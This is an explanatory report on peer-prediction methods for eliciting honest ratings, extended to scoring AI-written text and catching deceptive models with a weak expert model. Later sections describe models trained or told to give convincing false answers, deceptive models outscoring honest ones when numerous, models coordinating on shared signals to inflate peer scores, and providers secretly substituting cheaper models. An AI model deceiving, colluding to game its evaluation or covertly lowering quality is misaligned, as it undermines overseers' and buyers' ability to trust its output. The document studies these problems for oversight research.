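The method makes honesty an *equilibrium*, meaning that when everyone is honest, nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. This guarantee is weaker than the one a proper score gives when there is a real outcome, because it depends on the peer being honest too.

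Raters may also need a reason to look at the item. In this example, an honest rater's average penalty is 0.232, while someone who says "high" without looking averages 0.260. If looking takes effort worth £1, the evaluator has to charge about £35 per penalty point to make looking worthwhile, and add a fixed payment so that people will take part.

The evaluator must know the three probabilities in the example, and the raters must agree with them. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings. Raters who know something else about their peers remain a problem. An economist on a mixed panel may have a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal, and may shade their own rating towards that view. In the extreme case of a "yes man", who has an opinion and also knows what the boss is likely to think, no scoring rule can extract the opinion alone.

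### When everybody gives the same answer

Suppose the raters all say "high" every time, without looking at the items. The evaluator reads each answer as a 66.4% forecast that the peer will say "high", and the peer always does. The penalty is (1 − 0.664)² = 0.113, less than half the honest average of 0.232. A rater who switched to "low" would do worse, with a penalty of 0.347. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which the answers don't depend on the items. Always saying "low" is another, with a penalty of 0.169.

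Higher stakes make it more tempting for raters to all say "high". At £35 per point, doing so saves each of them about £4.15 in penalties, as well as the £1 of effort.

To deter collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after the ratings are in, looking for suspicious patterns and sometimes bringing in an outside expert. The evaluator can also fund each rater's payment from another rater's, so that the raters as a group can't make money by colluding, although colluding would still save them the work of evaluating.

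Other schemes have this problem too. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that covers two raters, one item and two possible answers. If the raters report only their answers, any scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher reward. Fixing the problem therefore requires something extra, such as a second question or more items.

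### Asking what other people will say

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, adds a second question. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. Their score is

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *k* is the answer the person gave, *x*ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, and *p*ⱼ is the person's own prediction. The constant α sets the weight of the second part, a logarithmic score for the prediction with a maximum of zero.

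The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 30% will say "low", but 40% do. Saying "low" then scores ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, while saying "high" scores ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.15, even though "high" is the majority answer.

This favours honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. A rater who has seen "low" expects that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. With the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 and a very large group, this rater expects to score 0.12 for saying "low" and −0.29 for saying "high".

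The evaluator no longer needs to know the probabilities, but the respondents must still start from the same beliefs. Lehmann notes that respondents in published datasets often start from very different beliefs. The original version also needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, although later versions work with two or three people.

The method also doesn't get rid of uninformative equilibria. When α is 1, a group's scores always add up to zero. An honest group therefore averages zero, but so does a group whose members all say "high" and predict that everyone will, which takes less work.

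### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to use several similar items to make raters who answer without looking score lower than honest raters. Suppose two raters both rate item 1, only the first rates item 2, and only the second rates item 3. The first rater earns 1 point if the two answers about item 1 agree, but loses 1 point if their answer about item 2 matches the second rater's answer about item 3. Neither rater knows which items will be used for the reward and which for the penalty.

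In the running example, honest raters give matching ratings 63% of the time on the same item and 50.5% of the time on different items, so they earn the difference, 0.125, on average. Raters who always say "high" match every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

The dissatisfied buyer is also better off being honest. If they say "high", they match a peer 54% of the time on the same product but 65% of the time on a different one, so they lose on balance. If they say "low", they match 46% of the time on the same product and 35% on a different one, so they gain.

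Rewarding only exact agreement can be too strict when there are more than two possible answers. A student who thinks an essay deserves a 4 out of 5 may also expect other students to give it a 5 more often than usual. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online-course platform didn't have the pattern that the original scheme needs. Their version, *Correlated Agreement*, counts any two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. No strategy then earns a higher reward than honesty, and answering without looking at the work earns less, but some dishonest strategies that use the rater's real impression can earn as much.

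The evaluator has to know which answers tend to occur together, or have enough items to estimate this. The items must also be similar and independent of one another. A batch of essays on one topic may roughly meet these conditions, but a single decision about whether to build a railway doesn't.

A more general approach pays raters for the *mutual information* between their answers, which measures how much one person's answers reveal about the other's. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, describe a family of such measures. One of them is

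Σ |P(*x*, *y*) − P(*x*)P(*y*)|

where the sum runs over every pair of answers *x* and *y*. P(*x*, *y*) is how often the two raters give that pair about the same item, and P(*x*)P(*y*) is how often they would if their answers were unrelated.

For honest raters in the running example, each of the four pairs contributes 0.0625, for a total of 0.25. If one rater starts saying "high" about a random half of the items they consider "low", the total falls to 0.125. If they say "high" about everything, it falls to zero. The data processing inequality guarantees that nobody can raise the measure by distorting their answers in this way. Swapping "high" and "low" throughout leaves the measure unchanged, so the evaluator needs some other reason to believe that raters use "high" to mean high.

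Estimating these frequencies can take many answers. According to Lehmann, one such scheme would need 20 questions per person if each question had ten possible answers.

### Agreeing about the wrong thing

All these schemes rely on each rater having just one impression to report. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that real raters have several, and that those that take the least effort to form are often the easiest to agree on. Students grading an essay, for example, can agree on its length at a glance.

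Kong and Schoenebeck give an example in which half the essays are good. A grader who reads an essay carefully judges its quality correctly 70% of the time. Writing and quality match (both good or both bad) in 80% of essays, and graders recognize good or bad writing 90% of the time. Half the essays are long, everyone can tell which, and length is unrelated to quality. The table shows what graders would earn under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, and how often the majority verdict of ten graders would be right about quality, based on these figures.

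| What all the graders report | Average payment | Majority right about quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 0.08 | 90% |
| Writing | 0.32 | 80% |
| Length | 0.50 | 50% |

The graders are rewarded about six times as much for reporting length as for reporting quality, and when they report length, their verdicts are no better than a coin toss. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help, because two graders who look at length agree far more often about the same essay than about different ones.

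Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any scheme that uses only the raters' answers and needs no prior knowledge of how those answers are distributed, there are situations in which some other equilibrium pays every rater more than honest, careful reporting does. Raters could be judging length instead of quality, and the evaluator would still see correlated answers.

Kong and Schoenebeck get around this by assuming that well-informed people can predict what less informed people will say. Most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. Someone who knows that the answer is Maine probably also knows that others will say Florida. Likewise, a student who has read an essay carefully can guess the grade it would get for grammar alone. Under the scheme, people report both their own judgment and the superficial one, and they earn a higher reward for information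 that the superficial judgments don't contain. But the evaluator has to know which judgments are superficial, or have enough tasks to work it out from the answers.

### Checking a few answers

Gao and colleagues prefer a simpler solution. In a large class, a teaching assistant grades a random sample of the essays. Students earn a reward for matching the assistant's grades on those essays and a flat payment for the rest. A student's reward then doesn't depend on the other students, so students gain nothing by coordinating.

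Paying a flat amount for the unchecked essays means that fewer essays have to be checked than if a peer-prediction scheme rewarded care there too. Gao and colleagues prove this for every applicable scheme they knew of.

The essay example shows why. Suppose graders can report either quality or length, and reading carefully instead of glancing takes extra effort that they value at 2 pence an essay. On checked essays, they earn £1 for matching the assistant, who is always right. A grader who reads carefully matches 70% of the time and one who looks at length matches 50%, so careful reading earns an extra 20 pence on each checked essay. If unchecked essays earn flat pay, careful reading is worth the effort when the assistant checks 10% of the essays. Now suppose unchecked essays instead earn Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, at £1 per point. Graders then earn 42 pence more on each of those essays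 if they all report length than if they all report quality. The assistant would have to check 71% of the essays to make careful reading worth the effort.

Larger rewards can make up for rarer checks. If matching the assistant earned £10, checking 1% of the essays would be enough, although students' rewards would depend more on luck. Another way to reduce checking is to arrange students in layers, as Luca de Alfaro and colleagues suggested. Assistants check only the top layer, and students in the layers below are scored by peer prediction. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the top layer has a strong enough incentive, but students have to know which layer they are in.

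Spot checks don't stop people from using a shortcut that works. In this example, one grader's impression of the writing matches the true quality 74% of the time, compared with 70% for careful reading, so a student who wanted to match the assistant would grade the writing. The loss appears only when the evaluator combines many grades, because ten graders who judge the writing mostly make the same mistakes and so correct one another less than ten careful readers would.

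The assistant's grade is also an opinion. Gao and colleagues assume that it may be noisy but isn't biased. If all the assistants prefer a certain style, students will be rewarded more for preferring it too. Still, this seems the most practical of the schemes wherever a trusted expert can judge a few cases. Gao and colleagues had already used such a system in a large class over three years and reported that it worked well.

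### Forecasts about the far future

For a question about 2100, no expert can supply even a few correct answers. *Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, divides forecasters into groups and rewards each group for how close its median forecast is to another group's. A group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. If the other group is trying to get the answer right, the best way to predict its median may be to try to get the answer right too. But a forecaster who knows a fact that the other group has missed gains little by using it.

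Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to overcome this by letting later forecasters see what earlier ones said. Forecasters arrive one at a time, read all the previous forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Each of the others is paid according to the final forecast *r*:

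payment = *r* ln(*q* / *q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*′))

where *q* is their own forecast and *q*′ is the one before it. This is the improvement in the logarithmic score, with the final forecast in place of the outcome. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 60% earns 0.10 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.06 if it ends at 40%.

A better-informed forecaster can stand in for the outcome because nobody can predict which way new evidence will move their forecast. Suppose an honest forecaster believes there is a 22% chance that a dam will still be standing in 2100. They will be scored against the forecast of a final forecaster who has all their evidence and more. That forecast may be 5% or 60%, but the honest forecaster must expect it to average 22%. If they expected it to be higher, they would already have raised their own forecast. They therefore expect to earn the most by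 saying 22%, just as they would if they were scored in 2100.

A dishonest forecaster could still try to mislead later forecasters. Suppose the forecast starts at 50%, and each forecaster finds encouraging evidence with probability 0.8 if the dam will stand and 0.3 if it won't. Someone who finds discouraging evidence believes the dam has a 22% chance of standing, but can announce 73% by claiming the evidence was encouraging. They expect the next forecaster, who believes them, to say 62% on average. But they expect the tenth forecaster after them to say only 29%, because by then other evidence will have mostly outweighed the lie. So the final forecast is a fair test only for people who forecast long before the end, which is why the last few get a flat fee.

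Forecasters who all repeat the same number don't improve on one another's forecasts, so those who are scored earn nothing. The organizer can also control how long the market lasts by setting the probability that it ends after each forecast. A probability of 1/60 lets the organizer score 50 people on average and pay the last ten a flat fee.

The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs and that their pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. The second assumption is hard to accept for questions about the distant future. If all the forecasters rely on the same engineering model and it is wrong, the later forecasters add little, and the final forecast will contain the model's error. Srinivasan and colleagues also leave out the effort of finding evidence, and they name experiments as the most important next step.

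### What people do when the payments are real

Lehmann considers the experimental evidence on all these schemes sparse and weak, and doesn't yet recommend them for use in science, policy or business. One reason is that most are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay.

In the first test of peer prediction, by Gao and colleagues in 2014, workers were less truthful than a control group on fixed pay. The workers, recruited online, received a private signal in each round and reported one of two answers. The researchers showed them what they could earn in each of the four possible cases, and they quickly learned to coordinate on dishonest answers that paid more. Coordinating was easy because the same people played many rounds. The game also favoured fixed pay, because telling the truth took no effort. Shnayder and colleagues mention another experiment in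 which uninformative answers didn't seem to be a problem, perhaps because participants had many possible answers and found it harder to coordinate on one.

Studies of the Bayesian truth serum look more favourable, but in most of them the researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" because it relies on people believing the claim, which is true only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold.

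It often works. Ray Weaver and Drazen Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate to charity, and Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee had students vote on whether to fund a public good. The table compares real donations and votes with hypothetical ones.

| Study | Real choice | Hypothetical choice | Hypothetical, after being told that honesty pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaver and Prelec, share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
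| Barrage and Lee, share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

In both studies, the statement brought hypothetical answers closer to what people did with real money. It had no effect in a survey about health, well-being and language skills, where people may have had little reason to lie. In a study of seven philosophical questions, it changed the answers to four, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect.

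Weaver and Prelec also provide some evidence that the formula itself can encourage honesty. They asked people which names they recognized, and some of the names were invented. In one experiment, participants saw their scores after each answer but were told nothing about honesty. They claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on.

In *Peer betting*, by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, people bet on whether the share of others who answer "yes" will be above or below a stated price. Suppose the price in the earlier example is 55%. Raters who saw "high" expect 66% of the others to answer "high" and should bet on more than 55%, while those who saw "low" expect 41% and should bet on less.

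In one experiment, participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the right one. Before guessing, they could draw marbles from that box by doing unpaid tasks. People who bet on the actual answer did the most tasks, those who bet on their peers' answers did fewer, and those on fixed pay did the fewest. People who gathered more evidence guessed more accurately. This is some of the best evidence that comparing people's answers with one another can motivate effort, though betting on the actual answer motivated more. However, a very similar scheme, the Bayesian market, made no difference to honesty in a separate study.

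The main trial of reciprocal scoring gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Those under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those on fixed pay. They were slightly less accurate than those paid by a proper score, but that difference could have been due to chance, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources. But Karger and colleagues had asked them to predict the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, whom the participants may have regarded as almost certain to be right. Two groups of ordinary people predicting each other's forecasts might not try as hard.

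Two experiments have tested simpler self-resolving markets, most of which paid traders according to the closing price. In one, traders estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as those in an ordinary market. Many had failed a comprehension check, though, so they may have traded as if the true share would determine their pay. In the other, which had only 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one and no better than chance on yes/no questions.

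Comparing people's answers may be more useful for finding good forecasters than for paying them. In 2021 Juntao Wang and colleagues ranked forecasters from old tournaments by five peer-based scores, without using the outcomes. Combining only the top 10%'s forecasts gave slightly more accurate results in many of the datasets. Those forecasters had no reason to coordinate, because nobody had told them they would be compared with one another.

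## Does comparing answers with one another work for text written by AI?

To reward raters for informative answers, an evaluator has to know how one rater's answer changes the probability of another's. The evaluator can learn this from past ratings when the only answers are "high" and "low", but not when the answers are two-page reviews, because no two are the same. A language model can estimate these probabilities for reviews because it can assign a probability to any text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced what appear to be the first peer-prediction schemes that use a language model this way. In later experiments, comparing answers has exposed empty reviews and planted lies. It is much less clear that comparison can identify the right answer when most models make the same mistake.

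### Turning text into a score

A language model estimates the probability of each next word from the words before it. An evaluator can therefore give it a finished text and multiply the probabilities of all the words to get the probability of the whole text. To score one review, *x*, against another review of the same paper, *y*, the evaluator does this twice, once with *x* in the prompt and once without it:

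score = log Pr(*y* given *x*) − log Pr(*y*)

Suppose the second review contains the line "The reviewer criticizes the small sample", and the model gives that line a probability of 2% before it reads any other review. The table shows the score for each of three possible first reviews, using natural logarithms.

| First review | Probability of the line after reading it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
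| Also criticizes the sample | 10% | 1.61 |
| Says only that the topic is interesting | 2% | 0 |
| Praises the sample as unusually large | 1% | −0.69 |

This is the logarithmic score, with the second review in place of the outcome. Subtracting log Pr(*y*) doesn't change anyone's incentives, because the first reviewer can't affect it, but it gives a review containing no useful information a score of zero.

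One review can also help predict another for reasons unrelated to judgement. Both may use the headings "Pros" and "Cons", or repeat the same technical terms from the paper. A long review has hundreds of such words and only a few judgements, so style and topic could easily dominate the score. Lu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite every review in a standard form before they compare the reviews.

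Someone who has read only the abstract can still write plausible judgements. Putting the abstract in both prompts corrects for this, because a review then gets credit only for what it adds. If the abstract mentions that the study had 12 patients, the model might already give the criticism of the sample a probability of 8%. A review that raises this to 10% then scores 0.22 instead of 1.61.

Lu and colleagues tried this on reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 lowered the average score, more so for GPT-3.5. But the scores were very noisy. Without the abstract in the prompt, switching to a GPT-4 review lowered the score by 2.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20.5. The changes were roughly normally distributed, so the human review must have scored higher only about 56% of the time. Including the abstract raised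 this to about 64%. That may be enough to pay reviewers fairly over many papers, but it is a poor way to judge a single review.

### GEM against a GPT-4o judge

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) turns the formula into an evaluation metric called GEM. GPT-4o first rewrites each review as a list of short lines, beginning with phrases such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer criticizes", that leave out details of the reviewed paper. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then supplies the probabilities. A variant called GEM-S also uses the paper's abstract.

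In the first test, an instructor had graded the feedback in about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. Scores based on the raw text had a correlation of 0.300 with the grades. Rewriting the reviews raised the correlation to 0.431, and adding an abstract raised it to 0.479. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to judge the reviews, the correlation was higher, at 0.537.

The second test used 300 ICLR papers. Xu and colleagues altered or replaced one human review of each paper and measured the change in the average score in standard deviations.

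| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete them, then have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace it with an AI review of the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The judge was much better at detecting missing sentences. But it gave higher scores to reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract than to reviews by people with access to the whole paper, which is a serious failure if the goal is to reward careful reading. It also raised scores for padding, but only slightly by comparison. GEM and GEM-S didn't raise scores for any of these changes.

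That resistance depends heavily on which model rewrites the reviews. When Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 90B for this step instead of GPT-4o, GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.274, and padding raised GEM's score by 0.14 standard deviations, slightly more than it had raised the judge's. An evaluator would have to repeat these tests after changing the rewriting model.

The mathematical argument for GEM also relies on accurate probabilities. If they are correct, the average score over many papers is an unbiased estimate of the Shannon mutual information between the two sets of reviews. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) points out that without correct probabilities, an evaluator can't get an unbiased estimate from any finite sample.

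Xu and colleagues used GEM to build GRE-bench, which ranks language models as paper reviewers. Claude 3 Opus ranked first among the models, but all of them date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is out of date. Several large models outscored the average human reviewer under GEM and GEM-S. When the researchers also put the authors' own statements of their paper's strengths and weaknesses in the prompt, the human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models were copying these points from the paper, while people didn't bother to repeat them. Whether people or models appeared to write the more informative reviews therefore depended on what the researchers treated as already known.

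### Using a weak model to catch a deceptive one

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses the same formula to evaluate and train AI models. Several models answer a question. In each round, one of them is the *source* and another is the *target*. A separate model, the *expert*, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source's score is the resulting increase in the log probability of the target's answer. Every model takes a turn as source and as target, without knowing which it is. The expert also sees how the source and target answered three earlier questions, which may help it learn their habits, but it never has to decide which answer is right.

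In the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer questions, with one copy told to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, a model with only 0.135 billion parameters. Training the fine-tuned model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters to pick the better answers worked less well.

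Three of the four copies were honest, so rewarding similarity to the majority might have worked too. Qiu and colleagues checked for this in their evaluation experiments by using equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, or models from different families, and found similar patterns.

In those experiments, the researchers tested how well the scores distinguished honest models from deceptive ones. LLM judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as the size gap widened. The researchers' explanation is that a capable expert can work out the target's answer by itself, so the source's answer has little effect on its prediction. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

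The reverse is a problem for the method. The table shows how the scores correlated with whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

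With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues note that comparing a continuous score with right-or-wrong labels produces low correlations, but this can't explain negative ones. They recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and choosing one based on the results. That seems sensible, but the evaluator still needs some ground truth, from tasks similar enough that the chosen expert will also suit the new ones.

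### What the theorems assume

Qiu and colleagues prove two results about honesty. The first assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under that assumption, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof also assumes that each participant has only one private answer to report or distort, so it doesn't cover graders who could all report an essay's length instead of its quality.

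The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as they don't differ too much and there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population. The number needed of each is at least

(16*C*/ε) × ln(*C*/ε + *A*/δ)

where *C* limits how strongly answers are related and how far beliefs differ, *A* is the number of possible answers, ε is the most a participant could gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With *C* = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a multiple-choice question with four options needs about 720 participants and 720 experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, the formula gives roughly 800,000 of each.

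Most of the experiments had a few participants and one expert. The method may well work with far fewer models than the theorem requires, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments, not the proof.

### Hidden answers aren't missing answers

The experiments used about 37,000 questions with known answers from existing benchmarks in subjects such as maths, science and law. The researchers hid the answers from the scoring method and used them only to check its results. This is the right way to test the method, but it doesn't show that the method works where no answer exists. Honest models should tend to converge on the answer to a maths problem because there is only one, but they may not converge on whether a firm should open a Paris office.

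The results also varied greatly by subject. Across groups of questions, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in maths, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Peer prediction seems to work best in technical subjects, where evaluators usually have other ways to check an answer. Even the humanities questions had an answer key, unlike requests for strategic advice or a paper review.

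Most of the deceptive models had also been told to give convincing false answers, though Qiu and colleagues got similar results with one model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback. But if a model makes a common mistake without intending to deceive, comparing it with other models may not reveal the mistake.

### When models make the same mistake

Suppose four models answer a question, and one gives the right answer while the other three make the same error. The expert initially gives each of the two answers a 50% chance. After seeing a source's answer, it gives an 80% chance that the target agrees. The correct model disagrees with all three others, so its average score is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Each wrong model agrees with two of the others and averages about 0.01. Training on these scores would teach the correct model to make the error.

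In principle, the correct model could still earn a good score if its answer helped the expert predict the others' mistake, and Qiu and colleagues argue that well-informed answers can do this. But the expert would first have to learn that this source's right answers tend to accompany a particular error by the others, which seems unlikely after three earlier questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same company. A model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their errors were more strongly correlated, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

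In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of LLM judges provides. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

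*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391 on one language task, so they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

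Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human range comes from earlier research, so the figures may not be directly comparable. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

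*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows why choosing models from different companies may help less than one would expect. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, they both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8.8%. Reducing the correlation helps, but the models' own error rates matter just as much. In one set of tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

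Evaluators can find some shared errors without an answer key by asking models about both a statement and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, both have made a mistake. But if they both accept only the false statement, evaluators can't tell their agreement from agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and that contradictions alone could prove at least 11% were false.

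### Collusion and the need for human text

Qiu and colleagues proved their theorems only for the case where one participant lies and the others are honest, but they also tested groups of four with one, two or three deceptive models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, but the results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

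Models could also coordinate without making false statements. Suppose every model learns to end its review by quoting the third sentence of the paper's introduction. The reviews would then predict one another better, although the quotation is unrelated to the paper's quality. The data processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the models are adding shared information rather than distorting the information they already have. Rewriting the reviews would probably remove an obvious quotation, but a less obvious signal, such as always criticizing the same aspect of certain kinds of paper, might survive.

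The training experiment wasn't a strong test of this danger because Qiu and colleagues scored all the answers before training began. Training therefore couldn't reward new tricks that raised the model's score. Reinforcement learning, which scores each new attempt, would be a much harder test of the method.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, propose a score that is harder to inflate. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both are about the same source document. If the model correctly identifies 80% of the pairs that share a source and 70% of those that don't, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. Unlike the logarithmic version, this score can't exceed 1, so a few extreme cases can't dominate the average. When they altered responses to game the evaluation, their method still ranked pairs of faithful responses above pairs with a problematic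 one 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for LLM judges. They acknowledge that models could still cheat by adding shared but unhelpful content.

Models have a harder time coordinating when their answers are compared with human-written text, because a model gains nothing from a private code that the human reviewers don't use. Xu and colleagues say that GEM needs reference reviews with original human information. If every reference came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might get the highest score just for resembling itself. Lu and colleagues chose reviews from 2020 because AI-written ones were rare then. An evaluator using recent reviews can't assume they are still rare. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, none of the participants' answers came from humans.

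### Informative isn't the same as correct

Even when the references are honest human reviews, a reviewer who finds a fatal error in a proof may get no credit for it if the other reviewers missed it, because the discovery doesn't make their reviews easier to predict. A reviewer who asks for more experiments will often get credit, since many reviewers ask for them. If two reviewers misread the proof in the same way, both get credit for the mistake. Robertson and Koyejo therefore describe their score as a measure of how much information a response preserves, not of its quality in general.

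Xu and colleagues tested GEM by deleting content, padding reviews and rephrasing them, but not by adding plausible false criticisms. A model could list every common complaint about machine-learning papers, some of which might match the human reviews. An expert still has to check whether the complaints are true. GEM-S could help the expert decide where to look by flagging reviews that add little to the abstract, but a low score is no reason to ignore a criticism that only one reviewer made.

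## How should an AI provider be paid when quality is hard to observe?

A *provider* is a company that sells access to an AI model or a service built on one. Providers often charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The buyer sees the answer and the bill, but not which model wrote the answer. A provider can save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model, and one bad answer doesn't expose it, because good models make mistakes too. This is an example of *moral hazard*, the temptation to supply less effort or quality when the buyer can't observe it.

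Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI* that charging per token can reward wordy answers, while a flat subscription can reward the provider for spending less on each answer. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whose creator attributed a drop in performance on complex engineering tasks to two changes: the model began controlling the length of its own reasoning, and the default effort setting became medium. The changes were meant to save tokens and time, so they aren't evidence of cheating, but a buyer would find it hard to distinguish them from cheating.

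Buyers can test whether a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit of resellers, which are supposed to pass requests on to the model they advertise. The auditor asks questions that the real model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and compares the reseller's answers with those from the official service. The audit detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services. But it uses the official service as its reference, so it can't show whether the official provider has changed its own model.

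Switching only a few requests to a cheaper model is harder to detect, and *API-TAIL* (2026) describes this as the economically relevant case. Suppose the advertised model succeeds 90% of the time and the cheaper one 60%. If the provider switches a tenth of the requests, the success rate falls only to 87%. A buyer would have to check about 670 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, even if they accept a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest provider.

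### A bonus for success

Under a *pay-for-performance contract*, the payment depends on the measured quality of the work, so the provider can earn more by using the better model. Suppose the cheaper model costs £1 per task and the better one £3, with the same success rates of 60% and 90%. If the buyer pays a bonus *b* for each success and nothing for a failure, the provider prefers the better model when

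0.9*b* − 3 ≥ 0.6*b* − 1

The bonus must therefore be at least 2/0.3 = £6.67. The buyer pays £6.00 per task on average, twice what the better model costs to run.

Now suppose the evaluator gets 20% of verdicts wrong in each direction. The better model passes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time and the cheaper one 56%. The difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18, so the bonus must rise to £2/0.18 = £11.11 and the average payment to £8.22.

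| Evaluator's error rate | Smallest bonus | Average payment | Value of a success above which the buyer gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | £6.67 | £6.00 | £16.67 |
| 10% | £8.33 | £6.83 | £19.44 |
| 20% | £11.11 | £8.22 | £24.07 |
| 30% | £16.67 | £11.00 | £33.33 |
| 40% | £33.33 | £19.33 | £61.11 |

The last column compares this contract with paying £1 for the cheaper model. If the buyer could see which model the provider used, they could pay £3 for the better one, which would be worthwhile whenever a success was worth more than £6.67. With a 20% error rate, a buyer who values success at £20 doesn't buy the better model, although it would add £6 of value for £2 of extra cost.

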